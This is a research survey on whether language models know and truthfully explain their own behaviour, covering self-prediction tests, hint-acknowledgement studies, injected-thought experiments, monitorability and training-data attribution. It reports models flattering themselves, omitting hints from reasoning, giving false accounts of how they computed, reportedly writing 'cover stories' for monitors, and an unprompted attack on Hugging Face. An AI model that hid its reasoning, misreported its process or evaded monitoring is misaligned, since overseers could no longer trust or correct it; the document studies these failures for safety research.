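Even leading models make simple mistakes when predicting their own answers. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school arithmetic problem. After Zeng and colleagues inserted a short misleading statement into the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten. Both models were shown the altered problem when asked to predict their answer, and both predicted that it would stay the same.

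In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for a task would use one of a list of standard functions, because that was the most common approach. It used one in only one of five attempts. The prediction was a reasonable judgement about how programmers write code, but it poorly described the model's own behaviour.

Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the scores of three families of open models, and some of the gain carried over to kinds of questions not used in training. Their tests across models suggest that the gain does not consistently come from privileged access. The benchmark was not designed to detect such access, since a model gets full credit for an accurate prediction whether it looked inward or reasoned from general knowledge.

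### Whether a self-description is about the model that gives it

In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar examined how much of a model's self-description is general knowledge about AI systems. They studied nine models from six companies, running three of the models both with and without extra reasoning, for a total of twelve entries. Nine tests covered behaviors such as discrimination, lying under pressure, misusing tools and cheating on a scoring scheme. In each test, they measured how often a model showed a behavior under many different conditions, then compared these rates with predictions of them.

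One test measured sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user. A model answered 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 academic subjects. Whenever its answer was right, a simulated user insisted on a different answer. The sycophancy rate for a subject was the share of correct answers that the model then abandoned. A useful prediction of this rate would be higher for subjects where the model gave in more often.

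Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama 3.3 70B how often it would give in, and it answered 0% for every subject, so its answers did not show where it was likely to fail. When they showed it the exact test questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.20. The average rate at which the other models gave in was a better predictor, correlating with Llama's rate at 0.37.

Averaged over the models and tests, the results were as follows.

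| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation; model answers about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation; model answers about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Model's earlier results; model answers about itself | 0.19 |
| Model's earlier results; a different model predicts | 0.28 |
| Exact test items; model answers about itself | 0.24 |
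| Exact test items; model answers about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test items; average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour; nobody asks the model anything | 0.53 |

The correlation of 0.04 may be low only because the description was too vague for the model to know what it was predicting. When the model was shown the exact items, the correlation rose to 0.24, but that could reflect either knowledge of itself or a sensible reading of the items. To separate the two, Blandfort and Pawar asked the same question about capable AI agents in general. If the model had been using knowledge of itself, its answers should have become less accurate. Instead they were slightly more accurate, by an amount within the margin of error.

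The figure of 0.35 for other models' answers is a little harder to interpret, because averaging several forecasts tends to cancel out their individual errors. Blandfort and Pawar also checked how well each model's answers fitted the behaviour of every model. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models, whereas an accurate self-description should fit the model that gave it much better than it fits others. Models also made no better use of their own earlier results than a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, which predicted more accurately from the same record.

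All this would mean little if the models behaved alike, because there would then be nothing individual for them to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the variation in each test was specific to a model:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r* ÷ *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. For example, if *r* were 0.6 and *c* were 0.9, the share would be about 0.56. It was about 0.04 in a test of academic knowledge, since models find the same subjects hard, but about 0.97 in tests where a model had to follow a company's rules while using tools. In some tests, then, a model had a great deal to know about itself. When models saw the exact items, their predictions added a little to what the others' behaviour already predicted (a correlation of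 0.12 after controlling for that behaviour), though this too may come from reading the items well.

The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. In the six tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower, on average, than those of AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when the models had seen the test items. In the test of academic knowledge, where a high rate is good, models estimated higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is less reliable than their planned findings.

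The wording of the question may be part of the cause. "Would you do this?" invites a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while a question about AI agents in general invites an estimate. In a follow-up experiment, 72% of the model's answers about itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of its answers about agents in general.

Larger models were not clearly better at reporting on themselves than smaller ones. On the four tests suitable for the comparison, the self-reports of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 0.02 higher, with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn from their training text how AI assistants behave, and that nothing in training rewards them for keeping track of their own tendencies. Their experiments cannot fully distinguish a model that does not know its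 tendencies from one that misreports them. A model may also behave unusually well because it recognises a test, which would make an honest prediction of its behaviour look wrong.

### How far the findings conflict

Binder and colleagues asked models about a single answer to one prompt, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked how often models behave in certain ways across many situations. To see whether this explains the different results, Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training with four models, using 30,000 examples. Llama 3.3 70B became much better at predicting its single answers, rising from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its reports about its general behaviour only went from 0.18 to 0.19. A smaller Qwen model rose from 34.2% to 70.2% on single answers, while its correlation for general behaviour rose from 0.13 to 0.20. A model can therefore learn to predict single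 answers without learning much about its general behaviour.

Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible reason, which they have not tested. When a model processes a prompt, its internal activity contains information about the answer it will give, and training can teach it to report this. But the activity for any one prompt does not contain the model's rate of giving in to users across 57 subjects, so the model would have to learn that rate as a separate fact.

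Training can teach a model facts about its own behaviour, but it can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour in a set of yes-or-no questions. In one version, the correlation between Llama's predictions and its behaviour rose from 0.47 to 0.84. Because the training also altered the behaviour, a model could end up partly describing how it behaved before the training. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other tests.

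The results on trained habits are harder to reconcile with *Strangers to Themselves*, because a liking for risk or for low ceilings also affects behavior across many situations. These habits were unusual and recently trained, and the fine-tuning may also have taught the models to describe them. Plunkett and colleagues did find that their models could describe ordinary preferences too, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.40 before any training in reporting. But they did not check whether a different model would have described those preferences equally well, and common sense may help a lot in guessing which breakfast cereal a character would choose. Blandfort and Pawar's tests are closer to ordinary use of a commercial model, whose habits nobody trained into it for an experiment.

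### Knowing a habit without knowing its source

In all these experiments, researchers ask a model what it is like or what it will do. To explain where its traits come from, the model would have to identify what caused them. It may report that it likes risk without being able to say which part of its training produced that preference.

Bozoukov and colleagues come closest to asking about origin with a prompt that begins "We have fine-tuned you to behave in a particular way" and asks which way that is. The prompt already names fine-tuning as the cause, so the model only has to describe the behavior. The version with a steering vector also gave the expected replies to the questions about gambles, although its weights were unchanged. Such replies would therefore not help determine whether the behavior came from fine-tuning.

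None of the studies described here directly tests whether a model knows the source of a habit. To test this, experimenters could train two copies of a model to like risk equally, one on gambles chosen by people and the other on gambles chosen by another AI system. They would have to match the copies' behaviour closely and keep any description of the source out of the training data. They could then ask each copy where its liking for risk came from. If the copies gave the same answer, or were right no more often than chance, their reports would not be evidence of where the habit came from, even if they described the habit well. If they were usually right, experimenters would still need to check whether an outside model could identify the source just as well from the copies' choices alone.

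Even if a model passed this test, the result would apply only to a habit with a single recent cause. The ability to prove theorems may depend on millions of documents and several stages of training, so a model that could identify the source of its tendency to take risks might still be unable to identify which documents mattered.

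## Experiments on whether a model's explanation matches how it reached its answer

A production account explains how a model produced a single piece of work, rather than describing the system's general habits. Experimenters can check one by examining the network's internal activity, or by introducing something that influences the answer and seeing whether the model mentions it. If they can do neither, they can at least test whether the explanation helps people predict what the model will do next.

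### Comparing an explanation with the computation inside

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the sum while another determines the last digit exactly at the same time, and the network combines the two. This differs from the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5 to get 9.

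Suppose the rough path places the sum somewhere from 88 to 97 (a range invented for illustration). The exact path finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Only 95 satisfies both conditions. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a rough estimate is enough and the network doesn't have to carry a digit.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such help. Claude's reply is a good justification of the answer but a false account of how the model produced it. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did much the same when they gave a plausible reason for choosing a pair of stockings.

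Other models also add in unusual ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that the models add by a procedure similar to moving a clock hand. Goodfire, an AI research company, describes a group of units inside a model that solves several smaller sums in parallel. For 6 + 8, it separately computes the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. These findings make it less likely that Claude's method is a quirk of one model. Showing that the other models also misdescribe their methods would require asking them how they add.

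Researchers are a long way from being able to check a model's explanation of a research proof in this way. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, that the tools may introduce patterns that aren't in the model, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words.

The case is different when a model writes out its steps before answering. The model reads its own text back as it continues, so the text may be part of how it reaches the answer as well as a description of it. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a problem that required the square root of 0.64, its internal activity represented the square root of 64, an intermediate step towards the answer. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily work out, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation,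 but they found no trace of one. This is evidence that no calculation took place, but not proof, because the method captures only part of the computation. When they supplied a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the number in the hint. Someone reading only the text might have taken all three for ordinary mathematics.

### Planting a hint

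Experimenters can also study the effect of hints without looking inside the network, and so can test models whose weights they do not have. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer. Then they ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint has the form "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model now switches to B, the hint was probably the cause, and the experimenters check whether the model's reasoning admits it:

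acknowledgement rate = switches where the reasoning admits the hint's influence ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

They leave out the questions on which the model kept its original answer, because there the hint may have had no influence to admit.

The best-known figures come from a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The study also found that when reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Rewarding a model for the right answer evidently does not teach it to say where the answer came from. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles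 and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the times a model saw one. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints that encouraged the model to agree with someone (53.9%). A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did.

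The best of these models did far better than the two from 2025, while the worst roughly matched DeepSeek-R1's earlier figure. The difference is imprecise because the rate depends heavily on the method used to decide what counts as an admission. In other work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On the hints that invited agreement, two of the methods gave the same classification barely more often than they would have by chance.

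The test also becomes less useful as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that stronger models are no longer misled by such tricks, which leaves few switched answers to examine. They quote Anthropic's statement in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that the company had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. High acknowledgement rates in open models from early 2026 are therefore not good evidence about the leading commercial models of late 2026.

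The results also depend on which part of the model's output the experimenters check. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A more innocent explanation may be that a final answer is short and leaves out most of the reasoning, including the hint. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint, even when the model mentioned it in its chain of thought.

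*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion makes the model reconsider option B, and it then finds a sound reason for choosing B. Its written reasoning describes a step that did lead to the answer, but leaves out what prompted that step. A model may also mention the professor when the hint made no difference to its reasoning, and a keyword search would count this as an honest admission.

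This objection is a good reason not to call every unmentioned hint a lie, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants to know where a result came from. If a system opened another researcher's paper during a session and then rebuilt the argument for itself, its account might contain only genuine steps and still omit the source of the idea. However, a one-line hint in a quiz only loosely resembles a paper, and a system that runs for days also leaves a log of the files it opened, which the developer could check against the account.

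### Whether an explanation helps to predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues propose testing whether a model's explanation helps readers predict the model's answers to similar questions. It should help if it shows how the model decides. This test does not depend on catching the model giving a false explanation.

They give a model a question, such as whether a man with a certain kind of chest pain and normal cholesterol has heart disease, and collect its answer and its explanation. They then choose a second case from the same data that differs in one or two respects, perhaps the patient's age. Another model, the predictor, sees the first question, the first answer and the second question, and predicts how the original model will answer the second. It makes the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score, called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the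 possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the NSG would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. An explanation that made every prediction correct would score 100%, a useless one zero, and a misleading one below zero. The NSG divides by the predictor's error rate without the explanation because a predictor that is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve.

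Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictors. For every model, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 36.5%). Using the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user led to the same conclusion. Among the smallest models, explanations improved with model size, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

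A model's own explanation also helped more than one from a different model that gave the same answer, even a stronger model. Mayne and colleagues attribute this partly to privileged access. They may be right, but the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, so a model that gives age too much importance in its decisions may also mention age too readily when it writes about patients. Its explanation would then be useful even if the model had not examined its own reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar found no comparable advantage when they asked models about general habits.

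Some explanations made the predictions worse. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was 15.1% for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it avoided active measures on principle. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation here.

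That apparent concealment of a bias was not typical. In a task about predicting people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two cases differed in education as when they did not, while differences in sex, race or age had no such effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the main problem is models' difficulty putting technical judgements into words, not concealment of prejudice.

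A high NSG does not show that an explanation is complete. For example, a model might judge heart disease by age and type of chest pain, but also lean towards "yes" because of a sentence at the top of every prompt. An explanation that mentions only age and chest pain would still improve predictions of the model's answers, because these vary between patients. The sentence is the same in every prompt, so leaving it out would not lower the score. What a model learned in training is also the same for every question, so an explanation cannot score higher on this kind of test by identifying it.

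An explanation can also be useful without describing the process the model used. Someone who had never learned to add could use Claude's explanation about carrying the 1 to correctly predict its answer to 47 + 38. But any correct method of addition gives the same total, so nobody can tell from the total which method the model used. This may not matter to a user who only wants to know what the system will do next, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the explanation as evidence of how the model reached a particular answer.

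### Placing a concept in the network

In *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added a concept directly to a model's internal activity rather than to its prompt. They recorded the activity while the model read text in capital letters and compared it with the activity for a control prompt. The difference was a pattern that roughly represented capital letters. They then added this pattern during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting.

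Adding such a pattern tends to make a model talk about the concept anyway, so naming it proves little. The researchers therefore counted a success only if the model reported something unusual before mentioning the concept. With the best settings they found, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It missed weak injections, and strong ones could make it incoherent. After an injection of "dust", it reported a tiny speck, as if real dust were in front of it.

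Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can explain how it produced its output. They inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply to a question about a crooked painting, then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually apologised and called the word an accident. But when they also added the pattern for "bread" to its internal activity from before the reply, it said it had meant the word and made up a reason, claiming to have been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after a line about the painting. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model uses its earlier internal state to judge whether it intended a word. If so, the model based that judgement on real information about itself, then gave a false account of why it had chosen the word. Some people in the choice blindness experiments likewise gave reasons for choices they had not made.

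*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and confirmed that models can notice an injection. Qwen reported an injected thought in up to 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in up to 31.7%, depending on which layer of the network received the pattern. Neither model claimed to detect anything in the trials without an injection, of which there were 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

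The models were much worse at naming the injected concept, with best rates of 13.9% and 12.9%. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. If the models could partly detect the content, one would expect near misses instead, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this view, they name the right concept only because the injection is pushing them to talk about it. This fits the finding that Qwen named the concept far less often when the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began.

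Researchers still disagree about whether models detect the content of an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have presented evidence that models do, but Lederman and Mahowald object that the experiment does not clearly separate recognising a concept from becoming more likely to say it. Lederman and Mahowald's own results depend a good deal on the setting and the wording. With one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed an injected thought of its own more often than either, so they count the effect as real there. With many other settings, Qwen was just as ready to say that a different model had received an injection, which suggests only a tendency to say yes to such questions. Lederman and Mahowald have since revised their first conclusion from that comparison.

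These findings may not apply to Claude, and outsiders cannot repeat the injection on it without access to its weights. If the findings do apply, they limit what introspection could add to an explanation. A model that could detect only that something odd had happened might usefully warn a user that it reached an answer in an unusual way, but it would have to guess what had happened.

### Training models to give faithful explanations

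In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models to describe their own workings accurately. They fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of correct explanations, which they obtained by examining or altering the network being explained.

The training used three kinds of question. The first is what sort of text activates a certain internal pattern, and the right answer might be "names of cities". The second is how the output would change if part of the network's activity came from a different prompt, such as one about Rome instead of Paris. The third is whether the answer would change if a piece of the prompt, such as "Hint: B", were missing. Researchers can check the model's response to this last question by removing the hint and running the model again, so the training addresses the failure that the hint experiments exposed.

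For the questions about internal patterns, Li and colleagues trained several models to explain the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. The middle column of the table shows how closely the explanations matched reference descriptions of patterns that had not appeared in training, on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers also tested explanations of the whole of the network's activity at one point, rather than isolated patterns. They had not used such activity in training. The right-hand column shows how well these explanations predicted when that activity would occur (a correlation multiplied by 100).

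| Explainer | Match with reference description | Prediction for whole activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the model explained) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| No trained explainer; copies the description of the most similar training pattern | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained its own internal activity better than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did, and the gap was widest on unfamiliar material. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But Llama 3 8B, a separate model, explained Llama 3.1 8B just as well. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar internal patterns, which make the target's activity easier to interpret, and not from being the same model. This is less like a person's knowledge of her own mind than the phrase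 "privileged access" suggests, but the training is still worthwhile because a developer could use the model itself or a closely related one as an interpreter.

Blandfort and Pawar's training changed the behaviour that it taught models to describe. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues found that a model's descriptions can stay accurate after such a change. They trained models to explain the predictions of other, similar models, but the explanations often fit the trained model's own current behaviour better than that of the models it had learned from. When they combined this with other training that changed the behaviour, the explanations changed too, without new examples. This worked only if the explanations used in training stayed close enough to what the model actually did. They report the effect for several tasks, including giving in to users and refusing requests, and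 for inputs that the training had not covered.

The gains are real, but neither study shows that they extend to new kinds of explanation, which are a harder test than new inputs for a familiar task. Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each kind of question, so we can't tell from their results whether a model trained to identify which part of a prompt mattered would also be better at describing how it adds numbers.

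This method may be hard to extend to longer tasks, because it requires correct explanations as training examples. Experimenters can find out whether a hint affected an answer by deleting it and running the model again, which takes seconds. To explain correctly how a system found a proof over several days, they would have to know which of thousands of steps mattered, which would mean repeating much of the work with steps removed. Without such examples, training could only reward explanations that sound right.

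### Models that write less of their reasoning down

Many of these tests, and much of the monitoring that companies do, depend on models reasoning in text that people can read. Researchers call a model monitorable if a person or program reading its reasoning can spot misbehaviour. This differs from faithfulness, since a chain of thought may leave out a hint but still plainly show a plan to delete a user's files.

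OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI added that its evidence came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, so the results don't show how often the model would do so in ordinary use. It also reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI's statement comes without measurements from any outside group, but a company has little to gain by inventing a weakness in its own product, so the admission is easier to believe than a reassurance would be.

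The reason monitorability fell is in dispute. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used a new technique in Astra, and *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) explains what that would mean. An ordinary reasoning model writes a piece of reasoning as text, then feeds the text back through all its layers to produce the next piece. In a looped design, a group of layers passes its output back through itself several times before the model writes anything, so part of the reasoning never becomes text. Every language model does some unwritten work, as the addition example shows, but looping allows more of it. Developers are drawn to looping because it lowers costs. Unwritten reasoning is also harder for a rival to copy by distillation, so a design that makes a model harder to understand can protect commercial secrets.

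Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning readable. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to such design changes, and promised to publish details of Astra's design later. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports OpenAI's position that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that this was unintentional. Without details of the design, outsiders could not tell how much of the decrease it caused. Among the critics Kahn quotes, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, made his criticism conditional on the report being true, and several others worried less about Astra than about companies that might take the technique further.

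An incident in July 2026 shows what investigators would lose if they couldn't read a model's reasoning. OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways for OpenAI and outside evaluators to piece together what had happened. Reasoning text can be the best available record of how a system came to do something, even if it is unfaithful in the ways the hint experiments reveal.

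*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, draws on conversations with more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. The article does not identify the models or the tests, or say how often this happened. In the replies Mills quotes, OpenAI's spokesperson mentions new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson stresses that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Neither confirms or denies the claim about cover stories.

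The article's two dozen sources show that the worry is widespread among people close to the companies, but they do not establish what the models did, because the article does not make clear how many of them described the cover stories or had seen the evidence. "Cover story" also implies an intent to deceive, which a false explanation alone does not prove. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was false too, and Anthropic attributes it only to imitation. To support a claim of deception, researchers would have to show that a model's internal activity represented the true reason while its text gave another, or that its account changed when it had reason to think nobody was reading. Only the companies can run such tests on models they have not released, and Mills reports that unreleased models helped to produce some of the year's most remarkable mathematical results.

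## Tests that trace an ability back to its training data

People can test a claim about the source of a model's ability without asking the model anything. If they have the training data, they can search it, or train another model without part of it. If they have only the finished model, they can look for statistical traces of a particular text or of another model's outputs. Of these tests, only retraining, or estimates of what retraining would show, can establish whether the data affected the ability.

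### Searching the training text

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so anyone can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches this data while the user waits. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, then keeps those least likely to occur by chance, which tend to be long and contain rare words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping results, and ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the conversation.

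For the largest OLMo model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer on one server with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage. Because the search needs only modest hardware, the main obstacle is access to training data, which most developers keep private.

Every match the tool finds is real, but it may be weak evidence of where an output came from. When OLMo correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, the tool found one line of the solution in the post-training data, a calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. Any model that could do the calculation might have written the same line, so the match doesn't show that OLMo copied it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues themselves warn against treating a match as the cause of an output.

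A missing match is also weak evidence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code in which the names of variables and functions had been changed. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source first much less often than a rival tool did. Each new name breaks a long match into short fragments, which many other documents also contain.

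### Ideas that leave no matching sentence

Developers can change a text much more than this before training on it. If a mathematician explains a new trick to a chatbot, the company might remove her name, have another model rewrite the conversation as a textbook exercise, and train on the exercise. A search of the training data for her name or her sentences would find nothing, although the model may have learned the trick. A summary can also pass on an idea without the original wording. In reinforcement learning, a user's approval of an answer may reach the model only as a number. In a dispute over user data, like those of 2026, a company could therefore truthfully say that a person's words were not in the training data even if her idea was.

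A model may reproduce a text exactly even when a search of its training data cannot find that text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to complete chosen passages, using data that contained no long stretch of those passages. One method was to train on many overlapping fragments, each too short for the search to count as a match. They had to know the passages to construct this data, so such data is unlikely to arise by accident, but a developer could construct it deliberately to pass an inspection.

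### Training again without the data

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also ran a retraining test on models with up to 2.8 billion weights. They trained a model and collected 50-token passages that it could complete exactly when given the first half. They deleted those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them.

Most of these passages were still in the data as near-duplicates or shorter fragments, and some others were predictable, such as a sequence of numbers. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Testing where a mathematical skill came from would be harder, because the tester would have to find every document that taught the skill in any wording.

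If an ability disappears when a model is retrained without certain data, that data probably mattered, although examiners should repeat the test because two training runs on the same data can produce different models. If the ability survives, the result is harder to interpret, because the deleted data may have produced the ability in the original model while other documents produced it in the new one. Similarly, a student who learned a method from one textbook might have learned it from another if the first had been missing.

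The test requires the full data, the training code, and the money for another run. A smaller model is cheaper to retrain but may lack the ability.

### Estimating the influence of training examples

Influence estimates try to predict the result of retraining without doing it. They ask how a model's error on a question would change if one training example had counted slightly more. For the removal of several examples, the prediction is:

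error after removal ≈ current error − sum of the removed examples' slopes

An example's slope is the rate at which the error changes as the example is given more weight. In a hypothetical case where the error is 1.00 and two helpful examples have slopes of −0.02 and −0.03, removing both should raise the error to about 1.05.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate the slopes exactly by working backwards through the whole training run. They tested the method on Gemma-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, by removing random 1% portions of its fine-tuning data and retraining it. The predicted errors correlated with the actual ones at 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The test covered fine-tuning rather than pre-training, and the method requires the complete training procedure, with the starting weights and the order of the data held fixed. According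 to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the calculation takes about as much computation as training itself. One calculation covers every possible removal, but each new question about the model's behaviour needs another.

Approximate methods can handle more data. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied one to all of the roughly 160 billion tokens used to pre-train a model with eight billion weights. Checking whether such methods find the right documents is harder, because usually nobody knows which documents those are.

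Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as what a made-up function returns, so that they knew which documents taught each fact. They then asked the model about a fact and checked whether each attribution method ranked those documents above all others. When one document taught each fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC found 70%. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, the figures were below 10% and 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the question reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. An ordinary word search did well throughout, but only because the invented facts involved distinctive words.

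Much of the failure came from how the methods score a document. They average over all its words, although only a few may state the fact. They also give little weight to words the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.99, the usual calculation shrinks that word's contribution to a hundredth of its size. Yu and colleagues removed this shrinkage and counted only each document's highest-scoring words, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

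This is encouraging for tracing facts, but a fact that can be stated in a few words is much easier to trace than a general skill such as writing proofs. For now, influence estimates are more useful for choosing which documents to investigate than for deciding which ones produced an ability. Computing them also requires the model's weights and the candidate documents, so outsiders cannot do it for most commercial models.

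### Testing whether a text was in the training data

An author who suspects that a company trained a model on her manuscript usually has the manuscript and some access to the model, but not the training data. Membership inference is designed to test her suspicion without that data. A model tends to assign higher probabilities to text it was trained on. Many texts get high probabilities from any model, however, so the more powerful tests also train reference models, some with the text and some without it, and check which group the suspect model resembles.

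Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran such a test under far better conditions than the author would have. They knew how the suspect models had been trained, and they used 128 reference models for each test, training more than 4,000 in all. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. For six models of different sizes, trained in a realistic way, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699.

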